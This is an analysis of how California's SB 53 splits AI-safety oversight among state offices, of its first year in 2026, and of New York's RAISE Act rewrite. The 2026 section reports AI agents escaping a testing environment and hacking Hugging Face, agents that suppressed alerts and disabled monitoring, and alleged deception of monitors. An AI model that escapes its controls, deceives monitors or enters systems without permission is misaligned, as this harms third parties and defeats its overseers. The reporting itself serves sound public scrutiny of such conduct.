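The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected its work under the bill to cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported on 20 August. The money would have paid for consultants and eight posts in the department's Consumer Protection Section for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could not absorb the cost and would need an appropriation to carry out the bill.

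### The text of 5 September

On 2 September, the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General and let that office change the definition of "large developer". By 5 September, legislators had removed both roles. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held another hearing on 11 September, and its staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

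The staff listed the removal of the rulemaking power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the end of the audit requirement, lower penalties and narrower incident definitions. They gave no separate reason for removing the rulemaking power. Before the change, the Chamber of Progress had complained that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". That was an objection to official discretion in general, and the Attorney General's power to redefine the covered companies was the bill's largest grant of discretion.

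The move to Cal OES is harder to explain, because it is not on the list of concessions and the staff gave no reason for it. In July, they wrote that law enforcement could respond to an emergency in ways that the Attorney General might not be able to. In September, they wrote the same about Cal OES, so faster emergency response does not seem to have been the reason. Saving money is not a convincing reason either, since the estimate for Cal OES was also in the low millions of dollars a year.

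The change may make companies more candid, because Cal OES cannot sue them. But Cal OES can pass any incident report to "appropriate state agencies", and the Attorney General's office is an obvious one, so a careful company lawyer would still write the report with a lawsuit in mind.

Anthropic, which had opposed SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, supported SB 53. In a letter to legislators, the company praised the bill for using disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". SB 53 resembles what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but does not have courts review the quality of a safety plan after a catastrophe. No official has to judge whether a plan is good, either before or after harm, so there was much less reason to create a specialist regulator.

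The Assembly committee approved the new text by 12 votes to 1. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### Cal OES: receiving and reviewing reports

A developer that learns more after reporting an incident to Cal OES can amend its report. This partly addresses the concerns of trade associations, which had objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days and had asked for a 60-day period to correct violations. The statute also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold.

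The public reporting channel only partly follows the working group's idea of combining mandatory and voluntary reports, because Cal OES may leave the public's reports unread. A user who notices dangerous behaviour that the developer has missed or concealed has no guarantee that an official will read the report. The statute also sets no deadline for reviewing developers' reports and no standard for the review.

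Cal OES also receives summaries of large developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, such as using an unreleased model to write the company's own software. Developers send the summaries every three months unless they notify Cal OES of another reasonable schedule. The July drafts would have required developers to publish the assessments, because the most serious risks may appear well before release, but under the final law the public does not see them. The trade associations still objected, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that hackers or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the summaries from anyone else.

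The law does not require Cal OES to do anything with the summaries it receives. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted text, shows that the duty to review covers only incident reports. The clause on sharing covers incident reports and reports from employees, and the yearly report covers only incidents. If a summary described a model that evades its developer's monitoring, the statute would not require any official to read it or expressly allow one to forward it.

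The Attorney General has the same power as Cal OES to share incident reports, and both may also share reports from employees. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. Neither office has to share any. If Cal OES received a report of a serious incident and did not share it, the Governor and legislators might first learn of the incident from the yearly statistics.

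California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of reports due from state agencies, lists the first of these yearly reports as due on 1 January 2027. They cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, which excludes any reports from the public that it chose not to review. Because only a few companies are above the threshold, Cal OES may also have to leave out details that would identify a developer, so a report on a year with few incidents might contain little.

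### How a federal standard could replace California's

Cal OES has only one rulemaking power, which lets it accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's. The process has three steps, according to the text of the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service.

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
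2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
3. From then on, the developer complies with California's section on incident reporting to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short of that standard, it violates SB 53.

Cal OES can designate a federal document even if it doesn't require developers to send reports to California. Suppose a federal agency issued voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents to it within ten days, and Cal OES designated that guidance. A developer that opted in and reported on the twelfth day would violate SB 53 without breaking any federal law. SB 53 can therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding, but only on developers that opt in.

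California could lose incident data, because developers that follow the federal standard could report only to Washington. The yearly report from Cal OES would then cover only the developers that had stayed with the state system. Cal OES would still receive summaries of internal-use risk, because another section of the act requires them.

The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke it once the federal document no longer meets the conditions, for example if a new administration weakens it. The committee's staff thought the clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. The clause also lets Cal OES spare companies from reporting the same event twice without the Legislature having to amend the act.

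### The Attorney General: lawsuits and employees' reports

The Attorney General kept the power to sue and can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. The 17 July text had a more detailed scale, from $10,000 to $10 million, based on the risk of harm and whether the company knew it was violating the law.

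The Attorney General does not receive developers' filings directly, but can read their published frameworks and transparency reports, and Cal OES may forward incident reports. To show in an enforcement case that a company has broken its own framework, the Attorney General will often need evidence of what happened inside the company, most likely from employees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues with authority over the matter. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover an outside specialist whom a developer hires to attack its model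 and find weaknesses, even if they see the same danger as an employee.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports. Companies report to Cal OES, while employees report to the Attorney General. If an engineer reported an incident that the company had concealed, Cal OES would not learn of it unless the Attorney General chose to share it. The two offices' yearly reports could then give legislators different impressions of the same year.

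### The Department of Technology: reviewing the definitions

The first version of SB 1047 would have put the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. Under SB 53, the department only gives advice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must review recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

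The act lists what the department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition where this is consistent with the act's purposes;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a company can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover it;
- how complicated that judgement is;
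- whether outsiders can verify it.

Legislators took this list almost unchanged from the July draft, where it would have guided the Attorney General's regulations. The analysis is much the same, but it now leads to a recommendation instead of regulations. The committee's staff say the department may still propose criteria that are not numerical, such as a model's capabilities. The last three items make that difficult, because a company can estimate computing power before training begins but usually learns a model's capabilities only by testing it afterwards.

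The department does not have to review the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so its yearly review does not cover the gap that leaves out thefts of model weights in which nobody is hurt. Its recommendations must also keep the law aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier. The July draft would have had the Attorney General warn legislators about dangerous models from smaller companies. In the enacted text, legislators acknowledged that such models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed", but they assigned no office to watch for them.

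### GovOps: the CalCompute consortium

GovOps, which would have written the rules under SB 1047, has no role in supervising developers under SB 53. It is to host a consortium that will plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The committee's staff explained that universities lack the computing power to do research at the scale of the large companies and so cannot keep pace with advances at the frontier.

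The consortium has fourteen members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 on the cost of building and running the cluster, who may use it and how to govern it. It must also make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California.

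The four technical experts have a narrower role than SB 1047's Board would have had. They advise only on the CalCompute cluster, with no access to incident reports and no say over the law's thresholds. CalCompute could help oversight indirectly if it let academics test frontier models at a scale they cannot now afford, but the consortium cannot start until the Legislature appropriates the money.

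### What only the Legislature can change

Most changes to SB 53 need a new act because no office has general rulemaking power. The main exception is the power to accept a federal reporting standard.

| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Raising or lowering the computing or revenue threshold | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Adding a type of critical safety incident | Legislature, with no office required to advise |
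| Requiring outside audits or setting minimum safety standards | Legislature |
| Letting Cal OES demand documents or order a remedy | Legislature |
| Raising the maximum penalty | Legislature |
| Replacing the state's incident-reporting rules with equivalent federal ones | Cal OES by regulation, for developers that opt in |
| Changing how often a company sends summaries of internal-use risk | The company itself, if the schedule is reasonable |

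Cities and counties cannot fill the gaps, because the September text also overrides local regulation of frontier models.

Lowering the threshold through a new act would take about a year even if everyone agreed. If the Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators follow SB 53's calendar, the Governor would sign the change that autumn and it would take effect in January 2028, when the evidence behind the recommendation would be more than a year old. SB 1047's yearly regulations, by contrast, would not have needed a majority in both houses.

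Leaving updates to the Legislature is slower, but there is a reasonable case for it. The thresholds decide which companies the law's duties apply to, and elected legislators are more directly accountable for that choice than an agency is. Companies also get a fixed rule to rely on when planning a training run, which may take months. The risk is that an outdated threshold stays in place. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could have updated it without waiting for anyone else, whereas a recommendation to the Legislature lapses if no member turns it into a bill.

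### Costs and funding

The work would still cost money, even though SB 53 divided it among existing offices. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature before the final votes gave the Assembly Appropriations Committee's cost estimates for the September text.

| Office | Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receiving summaries, reviewing incident reports, writing yearly reports and any regulations | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus significant one-time costs for IT and setting up the channel |
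| Department of Technology | Yearly review of definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
| Department of Justice | Lawsuits and the yearly report on employees' disclosures | At least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires staff |
| GovOps | CalCompute consortium, until January 2027 | $2.5 million in total, by its own estimate |

These figures are rough. The committee wrote that Cal OES's costs would depend largely on how many people it needed, and GovOps could not break down its total. The committee gave no figure for what it would cost the Labor Commissioner to enforce the whistleblower protections, the courts to hear cases or the University of California to run CalCompute.

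Nearly all of the money would have to come from the General Fund, the state's main account for tax revenue. SB 53 charges developers no fees and contains no appropriation. The University of California may accept private donations for CalCompute, but the act provides no comparable source of money for Cal OES. In August the Department of Justice said it could not do this work without new funding. Legislators then moved most of the work to Cal OES, which would have to pay for it from its existing budget or ask for more money in the next one.

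## California's offices in the first year of SB 53, 2026

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it probably fell outside three of the law's four incident definitions. Neither OpenAI nor any state official appears to have said publicly whether the company reported it to Cal OES. The Attorney General investigated OpenAI and sued it in November under older laws. In September, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing that bring back part of the work of SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models.

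### The reporting portal

By May 2026, Cal OES was running a secure online portal for SB 53 reports. Developers and members of the public can reach it through a link or QR code on the web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity centre, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* (Cal-CSIC), and file reports confidentially. The portal takes critical safety incident reports and large developers' periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

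The Cal OES page gives little help with deciding whether an event qualifies, the hardest part of filing. It quotes the clause on quarterly summaries and otherwise refers readers to the text of the bill. It gives no examples of reportable events and does not explain what happens to a report after it arrives. A developer's lawyers can work from the statute, but a user who has seen a model behave dangerously may not know whether the law covers the incident.

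The location suggests that Cal-CSIC's staff handle the reports, although Cal OES does not say so. Cal OES also gives no staffing or spending figures there to compare with the Assembly Appropriations Committee's 2025 estimate.

No public record shows how many reports Cal OES has received. The first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the register kept by California Agency Reports listed none as filed. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have reported any incidents.

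### What Cal-CSIC can judge

Cal-CSIC mostly helps public bodies protect their computer networks. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists the centre's reports on cybersecurity in local schools, on its outreach plan and on its spending of grants for state and local cybersecurity. Cal OES also uses the centre to offer California's public bodies free membership of a network that shares information about cyber threats.

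This experience helps with some SB 53 reports. People who deal with network intrusions should be able to assess a claim that someone has copied a model's weights, or that a model has attacked a hospital's computers. They also know which public bodies to warn.

Other reports require different knowledge. If a developer reports that a model deceived it, the reviewer needs to understand how the developer monitors its models and what the model had been told to do. A summary of internal-use risk might concern biological weapons, or a model that writes much of the developer's software. The rest of Cal OES's list covers subjects such as earthquake warnings, power shutoffs and emergency calls, and no title on it concerns AI. Cal OES may have hired or borrowed specialists in evaluating models, but it does not mention any on its SB 53 page.

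### The Hugging Face attack and the four definitions

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had been internally testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta later alleged in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days. He added that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

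SB 53 requires a report only if the event involved a frontier model and meets one of four definitions. OpenAI's most capable models have probably passed the frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations, so whether a report is required depends on the four definitions.

| Definition of a critical safety incident | Public facts about the attack | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
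| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Autonomous cyberattack, but no known harm near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No, on the natural reading |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Agents left the testing environment; no known injury | No |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents evaded a control; what they did to mislead OpenAI is less clear | Possibly |

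Some experts dispute that OpenAI lost control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that the models were doing a task OpenAI had directed them to do, with access it had given them for that task. The dispute makes no difference for reporting purposes, since the attack is not known to have injured anyone.

The definition on deception is much closer. Escaping from a testing environment subverts a control, but a model can escape without misleading anyone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegation is about OpenAI's models in general, and no court has tested it.

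The definition also excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion probably does not apply, because the test was meant to measure attacks on targets that OpenAI had chosen, not to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI or evade its controls. OpenAI could argue otherwise, since it had asked the models to hack and had weakened their usual refusals for that purpose.

The last requirement is that the conduct demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), a "warning shot". OpenAI could still argue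 that harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion was never close, but whether it had to report the attack depends mainly on whether the agents deceived it, and the best evidence on that is in its own records. If it had to report, and the 15 days began no later than its announcement, the deadline was 5 August at the latest.

A later discovery fits the definition better. In early October, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were already deployed, the exclusion for tests would be harder to invoke, and interfering with alerts is closer to deception than escaping from a testing environment is. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

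Summaries of SB 53 tend to leave out the definition on deception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) listed only the other three definitions for its clients. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that had materialised. A reader of either would conclude that OpenAI clearly had nothing to report, but that is uncertain.

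### Whether OpenAI reported it

Incident reports are exempt from public records disclosure, but a company can still say that it has filed one. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had responded to the incident by strengthening safeguards, reviewing more of its models' activity, notifying affected organisations and publishing its findings. He did not mention Cal OES. Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report. His statement does not show whether OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES, since the company could have contacted him directly. OpenAI may also have described the attack in a confidential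 summary of internal-use risk.

Newsom's administration appears to think that the current definitions miss such attacks or leave doubt about them. On 18 September he signed an executive order telling GovOps to consult Cal OES and gather experts to recommend changes to state law. One task was to update the definitions to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The Governor announced the experts five days later. Their recommendations were due on 16 November, and Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session. The order did not create a duty to report.

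Meanwhile the public depended on the companies and outside researchers for information. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency. But according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

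### A complaint about OpenAI's safety framework

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without required safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. In that report, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work autonomously over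 long periods.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety plan and mainly requires it to be honest about the plan and follow it. The group has a good point about timing, since a promise is less useful to anyone relying on it if the company can wait until release to explain what it means. But OpenAI had disclosed its reading of the framework, and a court might find that reading reasonable.

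No state office had the job of settling the meaning of the published frameworks in advance. SB 53 does not require an official to read them or ask for clearer wording. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. There is no public record that it opened a case over the allegation or sought a penalty.

The office was building its own expertise at about that time. In February, Bonta told Reuters about a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His examples were chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors or give instructions for suicide, so the programme covers much more than frontier models. The law firm Jenner & Block expects other states to follow California in hiring people with the expertise to enforce AI laws.

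### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information that Cal OES cannot issue under SB 53. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he described a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The press release named two new laws on chatbots and toys that his office was ready to enforce, but not SB 53.

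On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters called it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. His complaint makes two claims. He alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

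The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code, not SB 53, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the same two claims. SB 53 could still matter to the case, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice. Two of its provisions, neither of which requires an injury, match Bonta's allegations. He says that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework. He also says that the company misled the public, and McGuireWoods (2025) noted that SB 53's penalties extend to false and misleading statements.

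The older laws are not limited to catastrophic risk, so Bonta does not have to prove that the attack came near the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. They also let him ask for more than a fine, and he wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. But the civil penalties are much smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so he would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

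The lawsuit also made public a number that the state's reporting system had not. According to Bonta's complaint, agents slipped out of OpenAI's control more than 80 times in testing, by the company's own count. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The figure does not mean that there were 80 cyberattacks.

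Bonta says that OpenAI has withheld the details, answering his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. Even if OpenAI had filed reports on all of these events, SB 53 would have required only a short statement on each. The Attorney General had the power to demand much more, but in mid-November, when he was asking a court to act, he still did not have a full account of what had happened.

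Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said that the company took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, so the problem does extend beyond OpenAI, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

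Bonta can also hold OpenAI to a binding agreement it signed in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. Its security commitments include an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement arose from OpenAI's particular history and would not help him supervise other developers.

Private groups cannot enforce SB 53, so in November four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Neither incident seems to have injured anyone, so a developer would have had to report such an event to Cal OES only if it met the part of SB 53's incident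 definition that covers deception.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed two AI bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems.

The version of SB 813 that legislators considered on 1 July would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission by July 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of that version, describes a commission of seven members. The Governor would appoint five, representing a larger AI business, a smaller one, academic research on AI safety, civil society and workers. The president of the California Board of Accountancy and the Attorney General,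 or their designees, would hold the other two seats. The advocacy group Encode objected that the Governor would have too much control, and the bill's author agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee make one appointment each.

The commission would write *minimum compliance standards* to help auditors check whether a system meets state law, and *advanced safety standards* to identify systems that go substantially further. It would have to review its standards at least once a year. The commission would also set criteria for designating the most capable auditors as *independent verification organisations*, which would apply the advanced standards, and write procedures for suspending or removing auditors from the registry.

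This restores part of the Board's work on audits, but not its other powers.

| Question | Board of Frontier Models, final SB 1047 | Commission, SB 813 as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do with audit standards? | Approves or rejects GovOps's regulations | Writes the standards itself |
| Must large frontier developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2026 | No |
| Can it change which frontier models the law covers? | Yes, by approving new computing thresholds | No |
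| Does it see incident reports? | No | No |
| How long do members serve? | At the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for up to eight years | Four-year terms, with reappointment allowed |
| Which seats require technical expertise? | Weapons, cybersecurity, AI safety and two for AI academics | AI safety research |

The commission would have more security of tenure than the Board and a wider remit, because its standards would apply to AI systems of every kind. But it would have less specialised knowledge of frontier models. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Committee staff suggested that the bill's author add staff or have working groups draft the individual standards. The Chamber also complained that the bill was unclear about whether the standards needed notice and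 comment. This would matter much more if a later law made the voluntary standards compulsory.

The immediate effect on frontier developers is limited. An auditor could use a minimum compliance standard to check whether a company follows its SB 53 framework. Such a check might have helped resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the July text of SB 813 did not restore the audit requirement that legislators had cut from SB 53, and the staff noted that no California law yet required independent audits of AI systems. Illinois legislators had passed a bill in the spring that required large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and gave the state's emergency management agency access to the reports.

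Newsom's order of 18 September asked the experts to consider making verification compulsory. Under the proposals, an independent verification organisation would work inside each frontier company, check its safety framework and risk assessments, and test an emergency shutdown mechanism. The proposals resemble SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. Anthropic had also changed its position. In 2024 it opposed giving officials a say in safety plans before harm occurred, but the committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for blocking the release of models that failed.

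The order also directed GovOps to speed up work on both new laws, although the July text placed the commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency. That agency opened on 1 July 2026 under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Either legislators moved the commission before the final vote or Newsom wanted GovOps to coordinate another agency's work.

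## New York creates an office by amending the RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 without creating a regulator. The office in the Department of Financial Services came from a deal Governor Hochul made six months later with the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Legislators wrote the deal into S8828, which replaced the act's whole text. The amended act gives developers lighter duties than the June version but lets the office add to some of them.

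### The bill of June 2025

The June bill, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Before releasing a model, a company had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and send the redacted copy to two existing offices, the Attorney General's and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The Division is the closest New York equivalent of Cal OES. Both offices could ask for the protocol itself, and the company could then withhold only what federal law required it to.

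Companies also had to report safety incidents to both offices within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt, but it had to give "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have fitted this list more easily than it fits SB 53's four definitions, since leaving an isolated testing environment is a failure of a technical control. OpenAI could still have argued that the escape did not make harm on that scale more likely.

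The bill did not require anyone to review or act on the reports, publish statistics or advise on the law's definitions, and it gave no office the power to write regulations. The Attorney General could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could seek a court order. These powers also covered the bill's strictest rule, which prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

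The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* criticised this arrangement for letting the Attorney General decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. A judge would have made the final decision, so the Attorney General would have had discretion mainly over whom to sue. But developers would have had no regulation or official guidance on what "unreasonable" meant before the first lawsuit.

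An earlier print of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the Division a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Developers would have sent incident reports only to the Division, and the Attorney General could have seen them on request. Legislators removed the audits and whistleblower protections before the June vote.

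### Hochul's rewrite

New York lawmakers customarily wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. For a controversial bill, the wait can last until the end of the year. Hochul received the RAISE Act in December and had until the 20th to sign or veto it.

Early that month the governor proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with a minimally changed SB 53, according to two people who had seen her edits and described them to the journalist Issie Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. One of them summed up the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it", and said signing this version would differ little from a veto because the companies already had to obey SB 53 in California. New York would mainly have gained the power to punish them through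 its own Attorney General.

| Question | June 2025 bill | Hochul's proposal | S8828 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers have the main duties? | Those that spent over $100 million on computing | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Does the law single out models trained on a larger model's output (*distillation*)? | Yes, above $5 million in computing | No | No |
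| Does it ban releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm? | Yes | No | No |
| How soon must a company report an incident? | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What is the Attorney General's maximum penalty? | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Is there a new office? | No | None reported | Yes, in DFS |

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the public reason Hochul gave in her signing message, that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That fairly describes the ban on unreasonable risk and the duty to adopt "appropriate safeguards", but it does not explain her other changes. A threshold of $100 million in computing is as specific as one of $500 million in revenue, and a lower maximum fine does not make the bill more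 specific.

The push for uniform state laws explains more. Technology lobbyists had argued that state laws should match so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). There was also political pressure. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that this had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on her decisions, and Bores had recently raised $250,000 for her campaign.

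### The agreement of 19 December

The two sides negotiated through the week before the deadline and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), agreed on the Friday that Hochul signed. They started from California's text, and the sponsors negotiated additions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report once a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and small wording changes. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, where Hochul's version had "approaches". Gounardes also counted the new office as a gain, because it has broader authority than any office under California's law.

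Hochul signed the June text that day, on the understanding that legislators would replace it. Gounardes introduced S8828 on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after its signing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records it as in force from 19 March. So for eight days New York's law was formally the version that Hochul had refused to accept, with its $10 million penalties and its reports to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. S8828 ended this by moving the effective date to 1 January 2027, when the new text replaces the old.

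### Why the Department of Financial Services?

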